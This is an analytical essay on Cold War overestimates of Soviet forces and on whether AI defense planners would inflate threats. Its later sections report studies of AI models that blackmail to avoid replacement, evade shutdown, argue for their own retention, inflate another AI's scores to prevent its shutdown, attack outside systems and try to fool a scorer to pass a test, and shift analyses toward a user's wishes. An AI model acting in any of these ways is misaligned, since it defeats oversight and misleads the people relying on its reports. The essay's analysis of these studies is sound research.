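American analysts overestimated Soviet forces in the 1950s largely because they lacked information. Before satellites, they had to infer the size of those forces from test flights, factories and a few defectors. But sometimes they could have made better estimates from the evidence they had. In January 1960, Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said that his armed forces had about 3.6 million people, while the American estimate was 4.3 million. The CIA pressed the U.S. armed services to justify their figures in detail, and in many cases they could not. Within months, all the agencies accepted that Khrushchev's number was substantially correct.

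Satellites made it possible to count Soviet launchers, and Garthoff finds that estimates of current forces were generally accurate from the early 1960s on. Forecasts remained poor because photographs could not show what Soviet leaders had yet to decide. Photographs also could not show how accurate the warheads were. Better information therefore did much less to prevent the errors of the 1970s and 1980s.

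When evidence was missing, analysts tended to choose the more threatening reading to be safe, a habit known as prudent hedging. Even an agency with nothing to gain from a larger defense budget could do this. From 1946 to 1952, analysts kept describing the worst attack the Soviets might be able to launch in a year and a half to two years, and they pushed the date later as time passed. But hedging cannot explain why the same agencies later predicted too few ICBMs.

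Mirror-imaging can explain both overestimates and underestimates. In Garthoff's view, American analysts expected a large Soviet tanker fleet because they projected American priorities onto Soviet planners. They also regarded Europe and Asia as "peripheral" to the nuclear balance, which they saw mainly as a contest between the two homelands. But the American and NATO nuclear forces near Soviet borders mattered greatly to Moscow, which built many medium-range bombers and missiles to strike them. The estimators admitted in 1963 that they had "difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale". Some Air Force and Pentagon analysts could not see how a new Soviet air defense missile would be useful against American bombers, so they wrongly concluded that it must be meant to stop ballistic missiles.

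The ICBM forecasts were too low because analysts assumed that the Soviets would be satisfied with a few hundred protected missiles, which was enough to deter an attack. But the United States, which also said that deterrence was its main concern, was deploying more than 1,000. Garthoff finds it hard to understand why this did not lead the analysts to expect a similar number from the Soviets. American deployments would have been a better guide than American deterrence theory. A forecast that assumes a rival will buy only what it needs will be too low if the rival also overbuilds.

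In a November 1961 estimate, reprinted in a collection that Garthoff introduces, intelligence analysts acknowledged that the principles behind Soviet force goals could "only be deduced, and incompletely at that".

Institutional interest is the hardest cause to prove, because an officer who sincerely believes in a threat may write the same report as one who exaggerates it to win funding. But the pattern of disagreement among agencies suggests that it played a part. For thirty years, Air Force intelligence dissented from most NIEs on Soviet strategic intentions, and it nearly always argued for a more alarming view. It also argued that the Backfire, a medium bomber, could threaten the United States. The CIA thought the aircraft was meant for Europe and Asia, where the Soviets eventually deployed it. Garthoff judges that the CIA was the agency least influenced by institutional interest.

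Senior officials sometimes intervened too. In 1969, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, through an aide, objected to a draft paragraph stating that Moscow could not attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation. Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, removed the paragraph. The State Department's intelligence bureau then put it back as a dissent.

Officials also publicized alarming findings more readily than reassuring ones. Until 1983, official figures showed Soviet defense spending growing by 4 to 5 percent a year, although CIA analysts had determined in 1982 that the rate since 1976 was about 2 percent, with almost no growth in weapons purchases. The Reagan administration, which was campaigning for a larger defense budget, stopped mentioning the subject once the new figures came out. Its Defense Department also published an illustrated series, *Soviet Military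 Power*, which drew on intelligence but, in Garthoff's account, selected and embellished it to rally support for the American build-up. This exaggeration was deliberate, but the series was public information, not an intelligence estimate.

Interests can also push estimates down. Some members of Team B believed that civilian analysts played down military threats out of rivalry with the armed services. The panel also suspected that hopes for arms control sometimes influenced drafters. Garthoff replies that if the civilians did temper the military's pessimism, they deserve credit for it.

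### Forecasts for 1964 as a natural experiment

Comparing two forecasts for the same date can roughly separate the effect of institutional interest from the other causes. In December 1960 the Air Force estimated that the Soviets would have up to 950 ICBMs by mid-1964. The NIE of June 1961, which the CIA drafted, estimated up to 400. The Soviets had about 209 in mid-1964.

The Air Force bought missiles and bombers, and a large Soviet missile force strengthened its case for buying more. Its upper estimate was four and a half times the actual number of Soviet missiles. But even the CIA, which bought neither missiles nor bombers, gave an upper estimate nearly twice the actual number. If causes common to both agencies produced the CIA's error of 191 missiles and added as much to the Air Force's estimate, they account for about a quarter of the Air Force's error of 741. Institutional interest might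 then account for much of the rest.

That calculation favors the CIA because the NIE came six months later, when the evidence was improving. In August 1960 the NIE had allowed for up to 700 missiles by mid-1963, and a forecast for mid-1964 would presumably have been higher. The two agencies may therefore have been much closer in 1960 than the comparison suggests. The clearest difference between them is that the CIA had substantially lowered its forecast by mid-1961. The Air Force's forecast for mid-1965 fell only from 1,200 to 1,150 in the six months before the NIE, so waiting until June would not have helped it much.

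Both figures are also upper bounds. A less certain agency can honestly set a higher one, even if its best guess is the same as everyone else's. An agency also didn't need a missile budget to forecast high. Garthoff notes that the State Department's intelligence bureau made forecasts nearly as high as the Air Force's during the missile gap.

Army and Navy intelligence gave lower figures than the CIA and came closer to the truth. They may have read the evidence better, but they also competed with the Air Force for money, which gave them a reason to doubt a threat that would justify more Air Force missiles. Whatever the motive, their forecasts show that analysts could arrive at much lower numbers from the available evidence. That is the best reason for calling the Air Force's figures, and to a lesser extent the CIA's, inflated rather than unlucky.

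The comparison suggests that removing an agency's stake in the answer would have reduced the overestimate but not eliminated it, though it can't reliably show what share of the overestimate each cause produced. An AI system with no budget to protect, but with the CIA's information and habits of caution, might have made an error closer to the CIA's than to the Air Force's.

### Soviet estimates of the West

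Much less is known about Soviet intelligence. Garthoff writes that the evidence, though inadequate, suggests that Soviet analysts considerably exaggerated Western capabilities and hostility, including Western plans to start a war. In their estimates, analysts on each side assumed that the other would attack first.

In December 1980, the American military intelligence chiefs wrote that Soviet leaders were confident the nuclear balance had shifted in their favor. Only months later, in 1981, Soviet intelligence began an unprecedented alert for signs of a surprise nuclear attack by the United States and NATO. The alert continued through much of the decade, and alarm was greatest in late 1983.

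The alert is evidence of Soviet fears about American intentions, but it does not show that Soviet analysts overcounted American weapons. They had less need to guess, because McNamara had publicly discussed the size of the American force. It is also unclear whether exaggerated fears determined how much Moscow built. Podvig concludes that the build-up of the 1970s came mainly from the inertia of the Soviet military-industrial complex and the lack of any mechanism to restrain it.

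### How much the errors added to the American arsenal

It is also hard to say how many American weapons resulted from inflated estimates. Garthoff concludes that the estimates generally overstated the Soviet threat throughout the Cold War, with the notable exception of the 1960s ICBM forecasts. But he adds that the United States generally did not design its forces to match or counter Soviet ones. Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, doubted that the agency's military intelligence had much influence on policy overall.

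The armed services evidently thought the estimates mattered, since their intelligence chiefs fought hardest over the ones that affected their own programs. Podvig also argues, plausibly, that the window of vulnerability scare opened the way for a new American modernization effort, including the MX land-based missile and the Trident II submarine missile. The United States might have built some of these weapons anyway to replace aging missiles.

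It is harder to explain the American buildup after the missile gap with inflated estimates. By late 1961 the agencies had greatly reduced their forecasts, and the Soviet ICBM force stayed at about 209 launchers from 1963 to 1965. Yet the American stockpile kept growing until 1967, and McNamara settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Some of the new weapons were already on order, but the way planners turned estimates into requirements must explain much of the growth.

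## Whether AI planners would lack the motive to inflate

In the forecasts for 1964, the Air Force, which bought missiles, overestimated the Soviet missile force by far more than the CIA did. An AI system has no rank, pension or service to defend, so giving it the work seems to remove at least one cause of overbuilding. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Part of the Cold War excess came from armed services and weapons laboratories protecting their budgets and their survival.
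2. AI planners have no budget or survival of their own to protect.
3. Nothing about the way states would use AI planners gives them such a stake.
4. So that part of the excess would disappear.

### Why a bureau might ask for too much

Niskanen set out the classic economic account of organizational self-interest in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968). He assumed that officials try to maximize their bureau's total budget because salary, reputation, power and patronage all grow with it. He also assumed that a bureau offers the legislature a whole program for a whole budget, to take or leave, rather than selling its output one unit at a time. He considered the Department of Defense a "pure" case.

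His numerical example works for missiles. Suppose the first missile is worth about 200 to the legislature, in any unit of money, and each further one is worth 1 less, so that the value of missile number *Q* is 200 − *Q*. The average cost of a missile is 75 + 0.25*Q*, because a larger order drives up the price of labor and materials. Competing suppliers would expand until the price equaled the value of the last missile:

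200 − *Q* = 75 + 0.25*Q*, so *Q* = 100.

The legislature would pay 10,000 for missiles worth 15,000 to it. A budget-maximizing bureau keeps going until the total value of the program only just covers its total cost:

200*Q* − 0.5*Q*² = 75*Q* + 0.25*Q*², so *Q* ≈ 167.

The bureau asks for about 19,400, which equals both the total cost of the missiles and their total value. The legislature gains nothing from the deal, but it has no reason to refuse if the only alternative is no missiles. The last missile adds about 158 to the total cost and is worth about 33, so the bureau builds too many. An auditor looking for waste would still find none, because the bureau builds all 167 missiles as cheaply as anyone could.

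According to Miller and Moe in the American Political Science Review, critics have most often attacked the assumption that officials maximize budgets. Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, compares two officials. Abe has a budget of $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms, while Bernie has $1 million and no duties. Most people would rather be Bernie, so officials presumably want money they can spend freely. According to Brown's *Bureaucrats and politicians*, Niskanen himself shifted his attention to the discretionary part of the budget in 1975, and later scholars tried to show that Congress controls agencies better than he believed.

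The model has also done poorly in tests. *Budget maximizing governmental agencies* (1981) compared the model's predictions about the demand for public services and public employees with existing research, and neither set of predictions held up.

The Cold War record only partly fits Niskanen's model. In 1965 McNamara cut the services' program by almost half, rather than accepting or rejecting it whole. Still, the size of their request and the Air Force's forecasts are what one would expect from organizations with something to gain. The first premise requires only that self-interest added something to the excess, so it doesn't depend on Niskanen's exact predictions.

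Niskanen thought that even officials who cared little about money and a great deal about the public interest would maximize their budgets, because they needed funds to make the changes they believed in. An AI planner has no salary, but someone will give it a mission, so the same motive could apply to it.

### Whether AI systems protect themselves

An intent-aligned planner would accept replacement if its principal wanted to replace it. If the planners are intent-aligned, as stipulated in the question about AI planners, the second premise is true almost by definition. Experiments on current models are useful for judging whether developers know how to build such a planner.

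There is a theoretical reason to doubt that AI planners would lack the motive to inflate. A system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running, so very different systems might all learn to avoid shutdown. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that a system may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that these can outweigh any advantage in staying on.

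In the best-known experiment, researchers at Anthropic gave 16 models harmless business goals and access to email at a fictional company. In some runs the model learned that the company planned to replace it, and in others that the company's new direction conflicted with its goal. Models from every developer did harmful things in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals, according to the highlights in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*. In one scenario, the emails revealed that the supervisor who planned to shut the model down was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs.

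*Teaching Claude why* reports that Anthropic then changed its safety training and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. This is good evidence that training can remove a specific behavior, but weaker evidence that the newer models have no inclination to protect themselves, because they may recognize the test. In later work, Anthropic acknowledges that models may act differently when they notice they are being evaluated, and that it cannot confidently rule out subtle forms of this awareness.

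In a second experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research asked 13 models to solve a series of math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad recounts that three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow it, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when they told it that this instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

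Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation than a wish to survive. The company's researchers ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 16 percent of runs, the model tried something other than shutting down at once, despite an instruction to comply. Its written reasoning showed that it was trying to finish the math problems or save its progress. When the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It did so even when they told it that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. It also complied every time the shutdown came after the math was done.

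Readers of the post disagreed about how reassuring this is. One replied that the drive to finish the task was the whole problem, because a system that sees shutdown as an obstacle could see many other human actions as obstacles, and nobody can list them all in the instructions. One of the investigators answered that wanting to finish a particular task is much narrower than a general habit of self-preservation, and that the experiment is evidence only of wanting to finish the task.

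The narrow version is already a concern for defense planning. A planner whose task is to deliver a new bomber on schedule might resist a proposal to cancel it as these models resisted shutdown. It would then behave much like a human program office, even with no interest in its own survival. No one has run this experiment, but the remedy that worked for the math problems suggests telling the planner explicitly that cancellation takes priority over the schedule.

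### Arguing for one's own replacement

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) reports a test closer to bureaucratic behavior. The researchers gave 23 models 1,000 invented decisions about whether to replace one AI system with another that had better test scores on average. Each model made every decision twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The scores were identical both times, so a model that judged only by the evidence would give the same answer. The researchers counted how often a model chose to keep the old system when it was in that role but to replace it when it was in the role of the new one.

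Most of the models did this in more than 40 percent of cases. The rate was 61.3 percent for GPT-5.2 and 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When biased models played the old system, they invented switching costs and operational risks, but they dismissed the same costs when they played the replacement. The bias was strongest when the new system was less than two percentage points better, which left the most room for argument. It persisted in several models even when the researchers described the old system as a security risk.

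Longer reasoning lowered the rate from 77 percent, for a version of the Qwen3 model that answers directly, to 33 percent, for a version that reasons first. An explicit instruction to accept replacement cut these rates to 32 and 3 percent, respectively.

Migliarini and colleagues caution that their scenarios are stylized and that the results don't show why the models chose as they did. A model told that it is the system in use may be playing that role, as a lawyer argues for whichever client has hired her. That explanation would ease worries about AI self-preservation, but it is less reassuring for defense planning, where the instructions might tell a model that it is the Air Force's planner. When the researchers gave the models no role and asked them to compare two other systems, their choices were much closer to the ones they made as the replacement than to the ones they made as the system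 in use. A government could apply this by not telling the system which service is asking for a requirement.

Thorstad gives four reasons not to overinterpret the shutdown experiment. The models did no serious harm, the researchers studied only one task, most of the stubborn resistance came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions removed it in other tests. These are persuasive objections to the claim he is examining, that advanced AI would resist shutdown when it was about to cause a catastrophe. They matter less for biased advice, because a planner can distort a budget by inventing a few switching costs, without sabotaging anything. Models from several developers did invent such costs.

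AI systems may also be lenient toward each other. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at two University of California campuses had seven models evaluate another AI system or manage its files. Doing the job honestly would lead to the other system's shutdown. All seven models sometimes prevented this, though nobody had asked them to. Some inflated the other system's scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task and argued that the other system deserved an appeal.

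Google DeepMind had reported weeks earlier that models almost stopped scheming to save themselves when prompts no longer stressed the importance of their goal. Dawn Song, who led the California study, told Kahn that her prompts contained no such language, though she could not explain why the models protected other systems from shutdown. If this behavior carried over to planning, a ministry that used one AI system to check another's requirements might get a lenient review. That is far from certain, because the study did not test whether models would protect other systems from budget cuts.

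### Agents that wanted a passing score

An incident in July 2026 provides evidence about what drives AI agents. Agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without authorization and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

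Many of these agents had tasks that flaws in the test made impossible to complete as intended. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score anyway. They recognized that the attack was outside their assignment but thought it would help the group.

Self-preservation explains little of this. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their chances of passing, or that crashed their runs, because the results would be useful to the others. Some volunteers gave up little, because recruiters sought out agents with little of their computing budget left, and one recruiter pointed out that the volunteer no longer had a score to lose.

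The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions to check for cheating, and they put great effort into fooling it. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents got the idea from reading a paper about the test.

METR had to rely heavily on AI to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts, and it did not investigate how training produced the behavior. The agents were also solving security puzzles rather than writing budgets. But the incident shows that systems can pursue a score well beyond what their developer wants without having much motive to preserve themselves.

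The second premise therefore holds in a narrow sense. None of this evidence shows a model seeking a larger budget for itself, and much of the apparent self-preservation goes away with clear instructions or better training. The remaining attachment is to the assigned task and role and the expected score, all of which a planner's users and developers determine.

### A service that uses AI to make its case

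The motive could return most simply through the AI planner's principal. An air force that wants more bombers can instruct an obedient system to make the case for them. In the interceptor example, the air force's system recommended 600 because the air force had a job to do, not because anyone was trying to enlarge a budget. A service that did want a larger budget would give its system the same kind of instruction for a worse reason, and the system might have no way to distinguish the two.

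In Niskanen's model, a bureau gets its power from knowing how much the legislature will pay and offering it only one package. AI could strengthen both advantages. A capable system could study years of hearings and votes to find the largest program that Congress would accept, then produce a detailed justification for it overnight. It could do so without lying, by using only the assumptions most favorable to the program.

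The legislature could use AI too. In the numerical example, it accepts 167 missiles because it sees only one offer. If its own system could estimate the cost of a smaller program, the legislature would learn that buying 100 missiles would leave it 5,000 better off. Which side gained more from AI would depend largely on who had the cost data, and the service usually has it.

AI planners have one advantage over a human staff, which is that an inspector can read and change their instructions. Officers absorb loyalty to their service over a career, and no document records it. An inspector can also run the same question through the AI again with the service's name removed. These checks would catch a crude instruction to maximize the budget. An instruction to "ensure that the bomber force remains viable" could have the same effect but would be harder to object to.

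### Training on what reviewers liked

Self-interest could also reach the planner through training. Developers commonly improve models by having people rate their answers and rewarding the kinds of answers that get high ratings. Suppose a defense ministry did this with draft plans, and the raters were officers from the service that would carry them out. If the officers tended to prefer plans that funded their programs fully, the system would learn to write such plans. It would want nothing for itself, and its instructions would contain nothing suspicious. (Whether models already shift their findings toward what a user seems to want, known as analytical sycophancy, is a question about the accuracy of their threat assessments.)

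Planning is especially open to this. A forecast of a rival's missiles can eventually be checked, but if no war comes, nobody learns whether 200 interceptors would have been enough, so reviewers' approval may be the only signal available for training. The agents in the Hugging Face incident went to great lengths for the approval of a reviewer they had mostly imagined. A planner could similarly learn to propose the force it thinks a general wants, even if the general would have preferred a smaller one.

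A ministry could try to train an AI planner to keep budgets down. One of Niskanen's remedies was to pay a bureau's top officials less as its budget grew, for a given output. A similar incentive would be easier to impose on an AI planner, which can't unionize or leave for another job. But the remedy depends on holding output constant, which Niskanen acknowledged would require better measurement of what bureaus produce, and no one has a good measure of deterrence. Without one, a planner rewarded for cutting costs might recommend too little defense.

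Training against self-interest can also go too far. When Migliarini and colleagues gave models their real names and real test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any competitor, including some with lower scores. The researchers suspect that its safety training had made it too deferential. A planner like that would not defend its own role, but it might also fail to defend a conclusion that a service chief disliked.

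### Keeping the systems that give welcome advice

Even if every system on the market were unbiased, buyers could create a bias by choosing among them. Suppose a country needs 200 interceptors, and ten systems estimate that number with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 20. The highest of the ten estimates will on average be about 231. An air force that tried all ten systems and kept the one with the highest estimate would buy about 15 percent too many interceptors.

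The air force could choose the system with the highest estimate without being cynical, because officers who sincerely believed that the threat was grave would think that estimate the most accurate. The organizers of Team B similarly chose panelists for their somber view of Soviet aims. A treasury could choose the system with the lowest estimate and end up with too few interceptors.

Software is much easier to replace than a planning staff, so a military service could select for welcome advice faster with AI planners than it did with people. It could try a new system every few months and drop those whose advice was inconvenient. Vendors that noticed what sold would then have reason to adjust their systems to match. There is no public evidence that any armed force has chosen a planning system this way. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about permitted uses, not the content of advice.

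If officials asked an AI system which system to buy next, it might influence their choice. In the test with real names, Gemini 2.5 Pro favored replacement by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89 percent of trials, but favored replacement by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 percent, although Claude had the stronger results. A ministry that relied on such advice could adopt the biases of a product line and find it hard to switch to another.

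The selection problem is fairly simple to fix. In the example, the average of all ten estimates would usually fall within about 6 of the right answer. An office that didn't use the systems could also choose among them by their record on forecasts whose outcomes are known. Either remedy requires taking the choice away from the service that wants the weapons.

### Which principal the argument holds for

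The argument that AI planners would lack the motive to inflate fails when they work for an armed service. Replacing officers with AI would remove the officers' private interest in promotions and in jobs with contractors. But the service would still want a larger budget, and it would have a more capable staff to pursue one.

A defense ministry has more reason than a single service to want honest analysis, but only for some decisions. A minister must divide money among the services, and so has reason to want an honest comparison of bombers and submarines. The minister has less reason to want an honest answer about whether the total budget is too large, since the ministry gains from a larger one.

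The argument holds best for a head of government who has to fund the weapons or risks losing votes over them, wants to know the smallest number that would be enough, and controls the planner's instructions, training and selection. Under those conditions, AI could remove most of the excess that comes from the planning staff's own interests. But a leader who had won an election by promising military superiority would have a reason to welcome high estimates of the weapons needed, and an obedient planner would produce them.

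One drawback of giving the work to a single system under the head of government is that it would have no rivals offering lower figures, as the Air Force had in the Army and Navy during the missile gap. Niskanen wanted more competition between bureaus, and he complained that reformers' habit of merging them seemed "diabolically designed" to reduce it. A leader could run several planners with different instructions and compare their answers, but they would all still get most of their data on costs and performance from the services.

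## Whether AI would make threat assessments more accurate

Self-interest was only one source of error in Cold War estimates. The CIA did not buy missiles, yet its forecasts of Soviet ICBM numbers were too high in 1961 and too low a few years later. An AI system with no stake in the answer could also misjudge a rival.

AI might make such mistakes rarer, because it can read more evidence than any staff, attach a probability to each forecast and check how its past forecasts turned out. But it might also cause a new form of threat inflation, by telling users what they hope to hear and by leading every agency to make the same mistakes. Experiments support parts of both arguments, though more of them involve hospital prices and elections than weapons.

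### What more reading and better arithmetic could fix

Satellite photographs ended the missile gap by showing American analysts how few launchers the Soviets had built. AI can't make up for photographs that were never taken, but it can get more out of existing ones by examining every image of a factory instead of the few that an analyst has time for. It can do the same with intercepted signals and foreign documents. In a civilian example from Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an AI agent built by the forecasting company Preseen read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single tournament question. The article's writer, who works with Preseen, thinks AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week.

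This kind of effort might have fixed some Cold War errors. In 1960 the agencies corrected their inflated count of Soviet troops only after the CIA made the armed services justify it. An AI system could repeat that audit every month.

Arithmetic could have corrected other errors. In 1982, the CIA analysts couldn't tell which programs Moscow would cut, so they left all of them in the forecasts. A system that gave each program a probability could estimate the total without identifying which ones would be cut. If ten programs each had an independent 70 percent chance of going ahead, the expected number would be seven, and the chance of all ten going ahead would be less than 3 percent. Because real programs compete for money, that chance would probably be even lower.

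Regularly checking past forecasts against what happened should also help. It might have shown years earlier that the estimates of the 1970s and 1980s kept overstating Soviet modernization. But a forecaster can learn the wrong lesson from its record. A system whose forecasts of Soviet ICBMs proved far too high in 1961 would have lowered them, just before the Soviets began to build more than anyone expected. Long-range military forecasts are few and take years to check, so a system would have little to learn from before the rival changed its plans.

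### How well AI forecasts

The best evidence on AI forecasting comes from tournaments. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which AI systems, or bots, compete with ten professional forecasters chosen for their track records. In the spring 2026 round, both sides answered 99 questions on subjects from geopolitics to car deliveries. The professionals had three days for each question and the bots had 90 minutes, and neither side could see the other's forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on other questions, combined their forecasts, and compared the combined forecasts with those of the professionals.

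On a question whose answer turns out to be yes, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability of yes ÷ professionals' probability of yes).

A score of zero means the bots tied with the professionals. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, which means they gave the actual outcome a probability roughly 18 percent lower than the professionals did. Their average rose to −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. The four best individual forecasters that summer were still human.

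Other contests have had similar results. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The contest is open to people and machines. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

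Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the July result. The firm sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in disputing it, but its objections are reasonable. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the forecasters worked largely alone instead of in teams. The institute itself says the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The Metaculus tournaments are stronger evidence because the professionals answer the same new questions as the bots and can discuss them.

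Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems are copying market prices. In earlier work by the institute, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had access to. The Financial Times tested an AI forecaster on American interest-rate decisions and found that it did as well as the market. However, its written reasoning showed that it had relied heavily on market data. An AI defense planner estimating the accuracy of a secret missile would have no market price to consult.

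Defense planners also need forecasts to be calibrated, which means that events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 questions about whether something would happen. On average, they overstated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points. A planner with the same bias would tend to overestimate what a rival will build. Calibration has probably improved since then, because the best bots now nearly tie with professionals on the Metaculus score, which penalizes misplaced confidence. But *Telling the Future* reports that AI agents are still sometimes overconfident.

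Success in tournaments may not carry over to defense planning, which requires forecasts much further ahead. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months. In the intelligence estimates of 1965, analysts tried to forecast the Soviet missile force ten years later, and decisions about submarines and bombers depend on forecasts of that length. A forecaster at Mantic, a British company that sells AI forecasts, told the Hindustan Times that human judgment still has an edge over periods of years, although nobody has been able to test this rigorously. Mantic has already worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

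Planners also ask conditional questions, such as how many missiles a rival would add if the planners' country bought 200 more interceptors. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters.

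According to the same article, both human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress year after year. The 1960s forecasts of Soviet missiles failed in a similar way. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which works badly when what they are forecasting breaks with its past, as the Soviet ICBM force did.

### Secrecy and deception

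Satellite images could not reveal decisions that Soviet leaders had yet to make, and AI would face the same limit. It might infer a likely decision from budgets, speeches and factory construction, but no record of the decision would exist until leaders had made it.

A rival can also plant evidence. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen models on the work of analysts who trace cyberattacks. One task was to detect false flags, attacks that one group disguises as another's. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed false flags and false alarms, the best model scored 0.68 and the worst 0.29. Models also failed often when reports of the same incident conflicted. Filtering the sources and constraining the models' reasoning reduced the failures.

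These were 2025 models, and cyberattacks differ from missile programs, where an analyst can sometimes check a planted document against a photograph. AI could help with such checks by reading all the available evidence, so that a deception would have to be consistent with much more of it.

AI could also make deception easier to prepare. If an intelligence agency used a commercial model, a rival could buy the same model and test false evidence on it until the model classified it as genuine. No one could have tested false evidence on a CIA analyst this way. This risk is conjecture, and an agency could reduce it by keeping its model and instructions secret.

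### Findings that follow the user's wishes

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) describes an experiment designed to measure analytical sycophancy, the tendency to shift findings toward what a user seems to want.

They generated five years of prices for 50 imaginary hospitals, 18 of which merged, so they knew the true effect of the mergers. Prices eventually rose by 7 to 10 percent in three departments and were unaffected in the other three, for an average increase of 4.17 percent. The effect built up slowly among seasonal swings and random shocks, so an analyst could reasonably choose among many methods. A sound but simple analysis that pooled all the departments and months would find an increase of about 2 percent.

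Allen and Peterson gave this data to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, along with tools for running statistics. In a neutral version of the prompt, the user asked the model to determine whether hospitals raised prices after a merger. In a second version the user wanted to show that they did, and in a third that they did not. The researchers ran each version 30 times per model, or 15 times for Google's models, which cost more to run. They then repeated everything with the hospitals relabeled as retail stores, for a total of 2,160 responses. They had GPT-5.2, one of the 14 models, extract the findings from all the responses without telling it which model or prompt had produced them. A human coder checked 46 of the responses and mostly agreed with GPT-5.2.

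The most accurate models were often the ones whose estimates shifted most toward the result the user wanted. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 were among the best at recovering the true effects. All four sharply lowered their estimates when the user wanted to show no price increase, and the best models generally raised theirs when the user wanted to show one. Newer models tended to be more accurate but less stable, and the retail data showed the same pattern.

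Allen and Peterson suggest that the same ability explains both results. A capable model can find more defensible ways to analyze the data, which helps it find the right one but also gives it more ways to reach the answer the user wants. It may also be better at working out what that answer is. If they are right, a ministry that bought the model with the highest test scores could get the one most likely to produce the answer a general wants.

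The wording of the prompts weakens this conclusion. "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices" could be read as a request to argue for that result, and making the best case on request is part of an assistant's job. Allen and Peterson answer that a helpful assistant could present the findings charitably without changing the estimate. That is a good answer when the user will rely on the number. Still, none of the prompts included an instruction to put accuracy ahead of the user's wishes. In the shutdown experiments, a clear statement of priorities removed most of the unwanted behavior, and it might do so here.

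The trade-off between accuracy and stability also appears only with the prompt to show no effect. The closest military equivalent to that prompt is a request from a treasury official who wants to hear that the rival is harmless. Analytical sycophancy can therefore lower an estimate as easily as raise it, and whether it inflated threats would depend on who was asking. In the 1950s the armed services supplied most of the intelligence on Soviet military programs. If they supplied most of it again using AI, sycophancy would push most estimates upward.

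Neither study shows whether a model would slant a threat assessment to suit its user. The hospital experiment dealt with prices, which are very different from missile forces. Meng and colleagues came closer to intelligence work, but they didn't vary what the user wanted to hear. Researchers could repeat the hospital experiment with declassified evidence from the missile gap, but the models have probably read about the outcome. Spiro suspected that the models already knew the outcome in 27 percent of his forecasting questions. A fair test would therefore have to use evidence about an invented rival.

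### One missile-test record under three framings

Framing could change a military estimate without anyone misstating a fact. In an invented example, a rival has tested a new long-range missile twelve times. Eight flights succeeded, three failed, and one ended early, either because the missile broke up or because the rival meant to test it over a short distance. The rival has not flown the missile in the ten months since. It will have 200 of them in three years if the missile is ready, or 20 if the missile still has problems.

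Suppose that a missile that is ready succeeds in 80 percent of its flights and one in trouble succeeds in 60 percent. Each success then multiplies the odds that the missile is ready by 0.8/0.6, or 4/3, and each failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.4, or 1/2. Starting from even odds, the eleven clear flights give

(4/3)⁸ × (1/2)³ ≈ 1.25,

or a 56 percent chance that the missile is ready.

The remaining evidence is the flight that ended early and the long pause. When the system is asked a neutral question, it sets both aside because they fit either explanation. When it is asked to show that the rival is deploying the missile, it counts the flight as a success and judges a pause twice as likely after a finished test program as after a troubled one. When it is asked to show that the program is in trouble, it counts the flight as a failure and judges a pause twice as likely after a troubled program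 as after a finished one.

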